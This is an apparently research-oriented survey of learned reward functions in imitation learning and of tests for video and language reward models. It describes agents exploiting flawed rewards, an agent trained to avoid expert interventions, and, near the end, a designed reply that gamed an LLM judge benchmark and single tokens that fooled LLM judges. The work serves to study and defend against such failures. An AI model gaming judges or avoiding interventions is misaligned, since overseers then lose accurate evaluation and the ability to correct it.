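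Researchers must also label endings correctly. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a widely used environment interface, distinguishes a true terminal state from a time limit that stops the recording. An agent that reaches a time limit could have carried on, so it should not enter an absorbing state. The algorithm should add the estimated value of the last state to the return. A time limit of this kind stopped the idle Beam Rider agent.

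Wrongly labelling a step as the end of an episode can change behaviour even without any new reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop an agent mid-task, and further training aimed to make interventions rarer. When the algorithm treated each intervention as a true ending, the agent learned to avoid interventions even though the additional reward was fixed at zero. Its success rate fell sharply, because a policy that puts avoiding interventions above everything else may never do the task. The fix was to end the recording at the intervention but still use the next state to estimate the value.

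### Fixing the episode length

If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every return equally, so shifting rewards from negative to positive cannot affect the ranking. With a discriminator that always outputs 0.5, the random hopper and the expert then both score –693. Gleave and colleagues fixed the episode length in their benchmark by turning off early termination for Ant, Hopper and Walker, so a robot that falls stays on the ground until the time limit. Survival bias therefore cannot explain why GAIL matched the expert on Hopper, so GAIL evidently can learn the task from demonstrations.

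A fixed episode length also removes information that a learned absorbing reward leaves in place. According to the documentation of imitation, Gleave and colleagues' library, somebody designs the termination rule for each task, so the rule contains information about the true reward. In CartPole and Mountain Car, an algorithm can solve the task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. Learned absorbing rewards only let all algorithms use this information equally well. To make human feedback the agent's only guidance, Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments.

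The main drawback of fixed-length episodes is slower training. A robot that falls after 20 steps spends the other 980 on the ground, where its actions hardly matter. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a system that trains simulated animals to copy recorded movements, ends an episode when the body strays too far from the recording, which avoids collecting data from states the animal can't recover from. Researchers who use early termination to save time in training can still switch it off when they score the finished policies.

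Fixing the episode length can also change the task. Dsouza points out that when an agent reaches its goal and the episode continues, it is unclear what the agent should do next. Demonstrations may not fit the fixed length. In the recordings of people opening a door and hammering a nail that Orsini and colleagues used, people stopped when they thought they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps. The agent always had 200 steps, so it may have been impossible to match the human behaviour exactly.

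### Using a reward that can take both signs

A neutral reward such as $\log D - \log(1-D)$ is the simplest of the three remedies, since it changes only one formula. With this reward, an untrained discriminator gives the agent no incentive to make episodes longer or shorter.

The reward stops being neutral once training begins. A discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from an expert, so $D$ is low on most of the agent's steps and the reward is negative. At $D = 0.1$, a hopper that falls after 20 steps gets –44, and one that stays up for 200 steps gets –439. Kostrikov and colleagues say that agents trained with AIRL's reward often learn to end the episode early for this reason. To prevent this, the researchers combine the neutral reward with a learned absorbing-state reward. Fixed-length episodes would also avoid the problem.

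### What current libraries do

By default, the `imitation` library stops with an error when a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or preference comparison on episodes of varying length. They can override the check by setting `allow_variable_horizon=True`. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning or DAgger, which learn from individual steps and so cannot exploit the length of an episode.

The documentation lists a few reasonable uses of the override, including studies of the bias itself and tasks in which the termination rule is trivial compared with the behaviour. An example of such a task is a robot hand that has to solve a Rubik's Cube in episodes that end if the robot falls over. Even then, the documentation says researchers should disclose prominently that the episodes vary in length.

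The game-engine company Unity leaves variable-length episodes enabled, but its *ML Agents Overview* warns that Unity's version of GAIL has a "survivor bias" that can conflict with tasks in which the agent should reach a goal quickly. For these tasks, it recommends giving the GAIL reward a low weight, adding a separate reward for success, and lowering the weight further if the agent seems to ignore the success reward. This works only if someone can write a rule that detects success, so it does not help when demonstrations are the only guide to the task.

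A user can't tell from either default which sign a particular implementation uses. In the imitation library's source code, a small wrapper contains the formula that converts the discriminator's raw output into GAIL's reward. Running both EarlyTerm tasks tests the whole program, including how it handles the end of an episode.

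## Checking behaviour the reward was never taught to judge

Fixing the episode length stops an idle agent from outscoring others by lasting longer, but the reward for each step can still be wrong. A random agent often visits states that a competent agent rarely enters. If the training data hardly include those states, they barely constrain the reward there, but a neural network still outputs one. Suppose a learned reward gives a running robot 1 point per step and happens to give 1.2 to a robot lying on its back. Over 1,000 steps, the fallen robot scores 1,200 points and the runner 1,000.

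### Training a fresh agent on a frozen reward

Errors in a learned reward can stay hidden while the reward and an agent train together, because by the time anyone checks, the agent no longer visits the states the reward scores wrongly. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* calls this agent the sampler. The study tests the reward separately by freezing it and using it to train a second agent, the relearner, from random initial weights. The relearner starts out performing about as well as a random policy, so the reward has to guide it through behaviour the sampler no longer produces.

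The main experiment used Half Cheetah, where survival bias does not arise. Each run fitted a reward to 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected in 50 rounds. A program chose the preferred clip in each pair, using Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the true reward. The sampler trained for 1 million steps in some runs and 8 million in others, or 20,000 and 160,000 steps per round. For each setting, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each.

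When samplers trained for longer, they earned higher true returns, but the relearners earned lower ones. Clips from an 8-million-step run overwhelmingly showed good running, while clips from a 1-million-step run covered the full range of true rewards. Both runs used the same number of comparisons, so the better sampler's run included fewer comparisons of clumsy behaviour. This may explain the relearners' lower returns, but the study offers it only as a hypothesis because the sampler's skill and the mix of clips changed together.

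A grid world shows the mechanism more directly. A wall with a two-cell gap divides its 400 cells into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. A tenth of the 2,500 comparisons came from initial random behaviour, but the samplers then mostly stayed inside, so the data often covered the outside half poorly. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The study attributes the failures to "reward delusions", unfamiliar cells that the network happens to score above every familiar one.

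Averaging the outputs of five networks removed the failures, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The sampler's performance barely changed, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the improvement. If the networks' errors are independent, the error in their average varies only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, as much as a single network's error, so a false peak is less likely to rise above the real ones.

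Extra practice did not cause this harm in a smaller grid world, although the learned reward differed more from the true one after 400,000 steps. Half Cheetah's true reward is also very simple, and the study does not establish whether the same cause explains relearning failures in harder tasks such as Atari games.

When a new agent fails to learn from the reward, the reward may score random behaviour above competent behaviour, or it may rank the two correctly but be almost flat around random behaviour, leaving the agent with almost no signal to learn from. Scoring the reference policies helps to distinguish these cases. A high return for the random policy suggests a false peak, while nearly equal returns for several weak policies of different quality suggest a flat region.

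### The discriminator at equilibrium

In adversarial imitation, successful training itself erases the information that a new agent would need. For each state–action pair $x$, let $p_E(x)$ be the expert's frequency and $p_\pi(x)$ the learner's. An ideal discriminator chooses $D(x)$ to maximise

$$p_E(x)\log D(x) + p_\pi(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_E/D = p_\pi/(1-D)$, and therefore

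$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x)+p_\pi(x)}$$

Once the learner has copied the expert, the two frequencies are equal and $D^*$ is 0.5 wherever they are positive. Where both are zero, the first expression is zero for every value of $D$, so it gives no basis for choosing one value over another in training. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), which covers the type of network that GAIL adapts, says that such points "have undefined behavior".

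The three-square task shows how this affects a reward. The expert makes the two forward moves equally often. For every move to the goal, a random policy averages one step back and two moves from the start. The table gives the ideal discriminator's output against three learners.

| Move | Against a random policy | Against a copy of the expert | Against an equal mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
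| Middle to goal | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | any value | 0 |

The discriminator trained against a random policy scores the step back below the move to the goal. The one trained against a copy of the expert gives both forward moves 0.5 and leaves the value of the step back undefined. If that value were 0.9, the neutral reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ would be 0 for each of the expert's moves and 2.197 for each step back, so the pacing policy would score higher than the expert. In practice, the learner never matches the expert perfectly, and the network may retain some of what it learned in earlier rounds. But nothing in the last rounds of training preserves this, so the final discriminator is not guaranteed to rank a random agent below an expert.

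In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) say that researchers discard the reward after adversarial imitation. Their method keeps a separate reward network and uses a discriminator only to measure how the agent's states differ from the expert's. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports that new agents trained on f-IRL's reward matched the expert.

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested reusing an adversarial reward in *EvIL*. They gave a GAIL-style method 100 expert recordings, then trained new agents on its final reward in the same environment. The new agents ended with a negative return in Ant and stopped improving well short of the expert in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Older IRL methods solved a full reinforcement learning problem for each new reward, which effectively tested whether an agent could relearn from it.

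Their remedy keeps clumsy behaviour in the discriminator's data. They store recordings from every past version of the learner, which has an effect like the one shown in the last column of the table. They also average five discriminators, each paired with its own learner, and occasionally restart the learners from random weights. With these changes, new agents did significantly better, although training in Walker and Ant was still slow.

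Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, change what the discriminator has to distinguish. Instead of separating the expert from the learner, it separates successful recordings from failed ones, and that difference does not shrink as the learner improves. For a robot task with several stages, they train one discriminator per stage and define the reward as

$$R(s') = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\big(D_k(s')\big)$$

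where $k$ is the current stage and $D_k$ is that stage's raw discriminator output. Since $\tanh$ lies between –1 and 1, a state in stage 0 earns less than 1/3 and a state in stage 1 earns more than 2/3. A random agent that never leaves stage 0 therefore can't outscore an agent that stays in stage 1 for an episode of the same length, whatever the discriminators output. The rewards helped train new agents in three families of robot tasks with over 1,000 variants. The guarantee depends on rules that detect each stage, which somebody has to write. For opening a cabinet door, two yes-or-no rules were enough, compared with over 100 lines of code for the hand-written reward.

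### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations would leave some rankings open even with unlimited data and perfect training. A reward explains the expert's behaviour if no other policy earns more under it:

$$G_{\hat R}(\pi_E) \ge G_{\hat R}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the full set of rewards that meet this condition for a given policy. When all episodes have the same length, the set includes every constant reward, because both sides are then equal. Maximum entropy methods exclude constant rewards, because their bonus for unpredictability would make random behaviour the best choice. Fu and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true reward up to an added constant if the reward depends only on the state and the task meets certain conditions. When episode lengths are equal, that constant does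 not change which behaviour is best.

The condition only compares other policies with the expert, never with each other, and most reference policies are not experts. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that a learned reward can make the expert optimal and still give equal returns to two policies of very different quality. For example, if a driving reward gives 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, the expert does best, but a car that gets lost scores the same as a car that crashes.

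A ranking of recordings supplies the missing comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each ranked pair rules out every set of weights that puts the pair in the wrong order. When each comparison removes half of the remaining possibilities on average, removing a share $q$ of them takes

$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1-q}$$

comparisons, so seven are enough to remove 99%. The result assumes random constraints on the weights, which real recordings don't provide. Many pairs of similar quality may all rule out the same weights. A strict ranking also excludes a constant reward, provided the recordings are equally long.

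### Inspecting the reward directly

A learned reward can also rank every available policy correctly for the wrong reason. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for such cases by examining the reward network. They trained it to predict the true reward on an expert's play, which should be easier than learning from human judgements. In one task, a small grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in either of two corners.

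They first computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The true rule compares the images before and after a move, but the network responded almost entirely to the second image. They guessed that it output 1 whenever no goal was visible, since the agent covers the goal when it arrives. Tests on edited images supported this guess. The output was close to 1 when the goal was deleted, and close to 0 when the agent had just reached one of two goals and the other was still visible.

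Scoring a random agent in the original grid world would not have exposed the wrong rule, because the goal stays visible until the agent covers it, so the wrong rule and the right one give the same rewards. Agents trained on the learned reward even did well in a new version with a goal in both corners. Reaching a goal there earned about 0, but every other move earned slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best-rewarded move. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed the goals, because an agent would head for that object.

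In Seaquest, the reward network relied mainly on the score display, and removing the display made its output much noisier. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, and the network followed the ball instead. Researchers who test rewards on Atari games should therefore hide the score, as the Bayesian REX experiments did. Saliency maps are limited as a test because they also flag sensitivities that make no difference to the trained agent, so they are most useful for suggesting which edited inputs to try.

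### Random behaviour as the worse example

If a learned reward fails on clumsy behaviour because its training data contained too little of it, the obvious remedy is to add some and label it as worse. Disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), introduced by Brown and colleagues in 2019, automates this. It first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with a noise level $\varepsilon$, the probability of replacing each action with a uniformly random one. It ranks recordings with less noise above those with more, and trains a reward network on these rankings using the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, it trains a new agent on the reward.

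For the Atari games, they used noise levels of 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 recordings at each. The 100% level is the random policy. For the simulated robots, they used 20 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 95%, with five recordings at each. Features that become more common as noise increases should get a low weight, and those equally common at every level should get almost none. The table shows true returns for five of their nine tasks.

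| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 |
| Half Cheetah | 188 | 973 | –116 | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 |
| Pong | 14.0 | –9.5 | 8.6 | –3.4 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in all nine tasks except Pong. An agent rewarded with 1 point for every step did worse than D-REX in every Atari game but Pong, so the learned reward was more than a bonus for survival. The Half Cheetah result supports this too, since its episodes all have the same length. But each figure is the best of three training runs, chosen by the true reward, so a typical run would probably score lower.

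The paper guarantees that the new agent will beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls far enough short of the best possible return. The required shortfall includes the largest reward error in any state, multiplied by $2/(1-\gamma)$, so a single badly scored state could raise it substantially. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 200, and the largest error may well be in a state that none of the recordings contain.

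D-REX also assumes that the clone is better than a random policy and gets steadily worse as noise increases. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this may not hold in more complex tasks. On maze2d-medium, for example, cloning (AWR with zero rewards) did worse than the random policy. Adding noise to such a clone could improve it, and D-REX would then label the better recordings as worse. Noise is unlikely to produce an agent that sits still for a whole episode, so the training data may also need an idle recording like the one that repaired the Bayesian REX reward in Seaquest.

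Other methods take their bad examples from the learner. Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, argue that an agent behaves badly for most of its training, so its own behaviour can serve as a negative signal. They criticise an earlier method that learned its reward from expert data alone. That method trains one network to match the outputs of another, whose random weights never change, and treats a small mismatch as a sign of expert behaviour. Away from the expert's data, nothing determines how large the mismatch is. Blondé and colleagues train the network to reduce the mismatch on expert data and increase it on the agent's data:

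$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[h], \qquad \hat R = e^{-h}$$

Here $h$ is the mismatch. The agents learned difficult control tasks, including a simulated humanoid, from as few as 20 recorded steps. This shows that the reward can guide the agent it trains with, but not whether the final reward could train a new one.

### When the worse examples are too easy to recognise

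The NotYourRL team, which came third in the 2021 BASALT competition, found that a reward can learn little about the task from bad examples that are easy to identify. The team planned to have humans compare clips of play, but ran out of time and wrote rules to rank them instead. According to Shah and colleagues, the rules always ranked human players above the team's agent, and the agent above random play. They also ranked later clips in an episode above earlier ones, because the team assumed that most of the reward comes near the end.

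The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks. Training agents on its rewards did not visibly improve them, so the team submitted an agent trained by imitation alone. Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad clips were distinct enough to tell apart but contained too little information about the task.

That accuracy is weak evidence, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that each of the three sources supplies a third of the clips and that clips are paired at random. Two thirds of the pairs then contain clips from different sources, and a model that recognises only the source gets all of these right. If it guesses on the remaining third, its accuracy is 2/3 + 1/6, or 83%. The team's proportions may have been different, but a model could pass 80% without having learned to recognise a waterfall or an animal pen.

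A model may be able to identify a recording's source without using the behaviour in it. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that discriminators for robot videos tend to learn visual features unrelated to the task, and then give the agent an uninformative reward. D-REX avoids part of this problem because all its ranked recordings come from the same clone in the same setting, and many pairs differ only moderately in noise. Even so, its learned reward could penalise jerky movement rather than failure.

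Teams that use automatic labels should therefore report accuracy separately for each kind of pair. The most informative pairs are two clips of the same agent, with a person choosing the better one. Another possible explanation for NotYourRL's result is that the reinforcement learning step failed to make use of a reasonable reward. Scoring a few agents of known quality under the frozen reward would have helped to show whether the reward or the reinforcement learning step was at fault.

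### What random data can teach

Some random episodes go better than others by luck, and these differences contain information about the task if someone records how each episode turned out. Labelling every random episode as worse simply because it is random discards that information. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Holmes and Chi, 2025) uses it in a method called ARES, which is for tasks where the agent receives the true return only when an episode ends and must work out which steps mattered.

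ARES trains a transformer to predict an episode's return from its states and actions. It then masks every step but one in the network's final calculation and takes the output as that step's reward. When a new agent trains, each of its moves earns the reward stored for the most similar recorded move. The coverage problem is reversed when the recordings come only from a random policy. The data then lack competent behaviour, so even a skilled move gets the reward of the nearest clumsy one.

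The random datasets were small, with 100 to 1,000 episodes for three simple tasks and 1,000 to 20,000 steps for five simulated robots. Holmes and Chi trained each robot with two algorithms, which makes thirteen settings including the simple tasks. The rewards learned from random data worked better than the delayed true reward in seven settings, about as well in four and worse in two. Unlike the NotYourRL labels, these rewards were learned using the true return of every episode, so the result doesn't show that random behaviour is informative without true returns.

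All seven improvements came in tasks where the agent's behaviour can end the episode, such as CartPole and Hopper. There was no improvement in the four settings with fixed-length episodes, which were Half Cheetah and Swimmer with each algorithm. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning whether to prolong or end an episode. Holmes and Chi added a bonus of 100 for finishing CliffWalking, a grid task. They warn that a positive reward for any state before the last can produce an endless loop like the one in the three-square task.

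Half Cheetah may also have failed to improve because its random dataset had only 2,000 steps, or two episodes, and so only two returns to learn from. Swimmer had 20 episodes and still didn't improve. A control agent that receives a constant reward per step, positive or negative to suit the task, would show how much of the gain in the other seven settings came from episode length alone.

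## Testing video and language reward models with empty behaviour

Most of the learned rewards discussed so far served a single task. Robotics researchers increasingly use general reward models instead, which take a video and a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and return a score. Researchers don't have to define a true reward for each new task, but without one they have nothing to check the scores against. Behaviour that achieves nothing provides one check, because its correct score is obvious.

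Most of these models start from a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text. Developers either prompt it or train it further on robot videos. The models produce different kinds of scores. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that grade a whole episode from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Progress models give each frame a value between 0 and 1. Comparison models take two frames and estimate whether the second is closer to the goal.

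Progress models need a label for every frame, and labelling them by hand takes a lot of work. A common shortcut is to take a successful demonstration of $T$ frames and label frame $t$ with $t/T$, so the middle frame is labelled as half done. This is reasonable when the robot makes steady progress, but it provides no examples of a robot that stalls or undoes its work. A network can also fit these labels by estimating how long the video has been running.

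### A perfect score without the video

The usual test of a progress model is value-order correlation (VOC), which measures how closely the predicted values $v_1, \dots, v_T$ follow the order of the frames:

$$\text{VOC} = \text{corr}\big((v_1, \dots, v_T),\ (1, \dots, T)\big)$$

A VOC of 1 means that the values rise in step with time, and a VOC of 0 means that they have no linear relation to time. Researchers normally average VOC over successful videos, in which later frames should score higher.

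A score of $t/T$ is the frame number divided by a constant, so its VOC is exactly 1 on any video, including one of a robot that never moves. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey and benchmark by Liang and colleagues, includes this elapsed-time score as a control. The best real model reached a VOC of 0.929, below the control's 1.000. A low VOC on a smooth success is still a bad sign, but a high VOC doesn't show whether a model is tracking progress on the task or only elapsed time.

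### Robots that almost do the task

To separate the two, researchers need videos in which time passes but the task does not advance. Liang and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots for their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, which covers 52 tasks and five types of robot, with up to three cameras per run. The robots followed learned policies, so the failures were not staged. Annotators marked when each requirement was met, missed or undone, and a program converted these marks into a reference score that falls when the robot undoes earlier progress.

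Four sets of videos, which they call contrast suites, isolate the cases where a reward model is likely to go wrong.

| Suite | Example | What a sound reward model does |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot wipes with an empty gripper or presses a switch that does not flip | Scores the run below one that has the effect |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot neatly places an object in the wrong spot | Scores the run below a correct placement |
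| Persistence/Reversal | The robot knocks over a shelf it had filled | Lowers the score when the shelf falls |
| Visibility | The camera does not show the outcome | Signals that it cannot judge |

They tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised robot reward models, seven general vision-language models and Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers.

The two suites covering motion without effect and broken constraints measured false credit, which a failed run receives if its final score reaches the median for fully completed runs of the same task. Across the suites' 34 failed runs, the false-credit rate was 3% for Flora-Rewarder and 9% for Robometer, both specialised models, and 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It was 50% for VLAC-Cut, 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC-8B. The 3% rate represents a single run, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 15%. The ranking of the best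 models is therefore uncertain, although they clearly outperform the worst.

A separate comparison used 33 runs that completed none of the task, the closest the benchmark comes to empty behaviour. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 15% of them a score typical of a completed run. TOPReward did so for 58%, and the progress version of LRM-8B, whose output rarely changes, did so for 76%. All these runs came from trained policies, so they don't show how the models would score a motionless robot or random arm movements.

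### Losing credit when the work is undone

The reference score changed at 17,381 of the one-second steps in the videos, and 90.2% of those changes were rises, so a program that always predicts a rise is right 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues instead use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted changes that are real) and recall (the share of real changes that the model predicts). The program gets 0.948 for rises and 0 for falls. Its average of 0.474 is still higher than that of half of the 18 specialised models they tested with a single camera, so the score for falls is the informative one.

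The table compares it with VOC and with Kendall's tau, which here measures how well the final scores rank whole runs by how much of the task they completed. The general models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rated all the frames of a video in one request.

| Scorer | VOC | Ranking of whole runs (tau) | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
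| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |

RoboReward-4B has a higher VOC than VLAC-Cut but detects far fewer falls. Its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and its output stays the same on 73% of the steps.

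Most of the 1,702 falls came at the end of a failed attempt or after the robot dropped something. Only 66 were losses of something already achieved. Robometer lowered its score on 55% of these, compared with about 15% of all steps, so it was responding to the losses and not just fluctuating. One Robo-Dopamine model detected 68%, against a background rate of about 33%. VLAC-Cut, the best specialised single-camera model on falls overall, detected 15%, and RoboReward-4B detected none. The 66 falls come from only seven runs, so these percentages could change considerably with more data.

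In one run, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine models for this run. Five models' scores dropped to 0.05 or below, while those of two others, PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut, ended higher than before the accident.

Wrong placements were harder to detect than drops. The general models lowered their scores after a drop much more often than at other times, but hardly at all after the robot put an object in the wrong place. A wrong placement looks like progress to anyone who doesn't know where the object was supposed to go, whereas a drop looks like a setback even without the instruction.

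According to the study, frame-by-frame scores track elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. On runs that ended unfinished or lost progress, scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually correlated better with elapsed time than with the reference score.

Final scores were more useful. Of the tenth of runs that RoboReward-4B scored highest, 93% were fully completed, compared with 47% of randomly selected runs. A model can therefore filter recordings well even if it is poor at rewarding a robot step by step.

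### Videos that don't show the task

A reward model can also receive video that shows nothing relevant to the task, as was the case for 22 of the videos. When Liang and colleagues gave the general models two frames at a time from these videos and asked whether the second was closer to the goal, six of the seven models output "yes" on 55% to 99% of the steps.

The prompt explains part of this, because it allowed only "closer" or "further", with no option for "unchanged" or "cannot tell". "Closer" was also the best guess, since the hidden task was advancing on 182 of the 194 steps. When the general models rated all the frames of a video together and could repeat a score, their ratings hardly changed, and at most 7.2% of the steps showed a rise. The exception was Jev 1.14, which still predicted a rise on 59% of the steps.

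A test with blank or irrelevant video therefore has to count an unchanged score as correct. Otherwise it measures forced guesses and can fail a model that responds correctly. Liang and colleagues point out this fault in their own test of direction, which counted an unchanged score as an error.

### Near-perfect order, near-chance failure detection

Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressFlip*, found a similar gap on long tasks, including mixing a whiskey sour in 17 stages and clearing a table in 21. A person watched the robot and took over when it was about to fail. The recording therefore shows a failure just before each takeover and a recovery just after it, so nobody has to label frames.

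The table gives their real-robot results as percentages. I-AUROC measures how well a model's scores separate failing from normal behaviour around a takeover, and guessing would give about 50%.

| Model | VOC | I-AUROC | Score drops at a failure | Recovery scores above failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | 99.7 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 55.2 |
| TimeRewarder | 99.8 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 41.7 |
| SARM | 99.7 | 56.4 | 50.6 | 58.3 |
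| STEAM | 99.6 | 55.4 | 66.7 | 60.4 |
| ProgressFlip | 99.9 | 69.8 | 85.4 | 80.2 |

The five VOCs differ by at most 0.3 points, so they are almost no help in choosing a model. The first three models detected failures at about chance on every measure. STEAM did somewhat better, with a drop at two thirds of the failures. In simulation, the four rival models had VOCs of 94% to 99.7% and I-AUROCs of 46% to 56%, while ProgressFlip had an I-AUROC of 65%.

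ProgressFlip estimates progress between two frames. For demonstrations and recoveries, it learns to predict how many steps separate them. For failures, Gu and colleagues know that progress has stopped or reversed, but not by how much. They therefore use a penalty that disappears once the predicted progress $\Delta$ falls below a small negative margin:

$$L_{\text{failure}} = \max(0,\ \Delta + m), \qquad m > 0$$

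An alternative would be to treat ten steps of failure as ten steps backwards. That is wrong for a robot that has merely stalled, and on the table-clearing task it cut the I-AUROC from 91.8% to 60.1%. (These figures come from a separate test limited to the moments before takeovers, so they aren't comparable with the table.)

The same experiments showed that such a test can mislead if the first frame comes from before a person takes over and the second from after, because the policy gets credit for the person's recovery. On the cocktail task, allowing such pairs changed the average score during failures from –0.16 to +0.15.

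ProgressFlip had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the same kind of takeover that the test measures. But its scores were also more useful for training policies. Gu and colleagues trained new policies to imitate recorded actions, weighted by each model's scores. Over six tasks, the policies succeeded 70.8% of the time with ProgressFlip, 59.2% with STEAM and 46.8% with TimeRewarder, against 14.4% for plain cloning.

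TimeRewarder's result is surprising because the model detected failures no better than chance. With every reward model, the weighting scheme also gave extra weight to stages where the robot often failed, which may account for much of the gain over cloning. Training a policy with the same stage weights and a constant progress score would show how much of the gain comes from the stage weights.

### Failures that scored five out of five

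Lee and colleagues describe three errors that are easy for a person to spot, all made by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, when grading runs on their scale of 1 to 5. In one run, the robot's gripper slumped to the right of a drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the run a 5. It also gave a 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have put it. It gave only a 2 to a run in which the robot opened the drawer.

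The model described the first video as showing the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. It had identified the objects correctly but added the usual ending, which the video didn't show. A video of an arm that approaches an object and then stops is a good test for this error, perhaps better than random movement, which suggests no particular ending.

These mistakes affect training. Lee and colleagues used three sources of reward to improve a robot's policy on the same two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result.

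| Reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's training data came mostly from successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures. They cut some videos short and paired others with instructions that the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns 1 out of 5 if the instruction was to clean the pot. Pairing videos with the wrong instructions is also an easy way to test any video reward model. The robot moves competently but does not do the instructed task, so a model that rewards smooth, purposeful movement will score the video too highly.

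When the smaller RoboReward model was trained without these artificial failures, its average error on the RoboReward benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 grades. On the part of the benchmark with failures from real trials, the error hardly changed (0.806 with artificial failures in training and 0.797 without). The rest of the benchmark contains artificial failures made in the same way as those in the training data, so some of the benefit may be specific to that kind of failure. Cutting a video short or changing its instruction doesn't produce examples of a robot undoing its work, which may be another reason RoboReward-4B caught none of the lost achievements in RRM-Bench-1K.

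Trivial graders also help interpret these errors. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2, and answering at random would give 1.6. The larger RoboReward model's error was 0.665, the lowest of 22 models. Four models had errors above 1.2, and the worst, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, had 1.607. The benchmark's grades may not be equally common, so its users should calculate both baselines from the actual labels.

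### Empty and aimless behaviour in text

For a language-model judge, which scores written answers, the equivalent of a motionless robot is a blank reply, a stock sentence or an answer to a different question. In the best-known result of this kind, from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted the same reply to every question in AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with a reference answer. The reply achieved an 86.5% win rate.

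That reply was designed to win, so it is not a naive baseline. Its success shows that deliberate cheating could work against the judge, but not that the judge preferred blank or irrelevant answers. A judge can reject every blank reply and still score a designed one highly, so the two tests need separate results.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models that judge an answer by comparing it with a reference solution. The judges often accepted as correct a lone colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Training a judge on answers that were cut off near the start and labelled as wrong made it much more robust.

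Random behaviour is a useful test for models that score an agent's actions in text. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,454 recordings from five text environments covering household chores, science experiments, online shopping, text adventures and stacking blocks. Half are successes, in which the true reward rises evenly from the expert's first step to the last. They added up to three random steps around the expert's actions so that the reward would be harder to predict from a recording's length.

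In the other half of the recordings, a random policy attempts the same tasks, and every step has a true reward of 0. For example, when the task is to put a hot potato on the dining table, the expert fetches the potato, heats it and takes it to the table. The random policy visits a stove burner, opens an empty drawer and goes to the toaster. Shen and colleagues discarded any random recording that matched part of an expert's, so that they would not label an accidental success as a failure. This keeps the labels accurate but also removes some of the harder cases, in which a random agent does part of the task.

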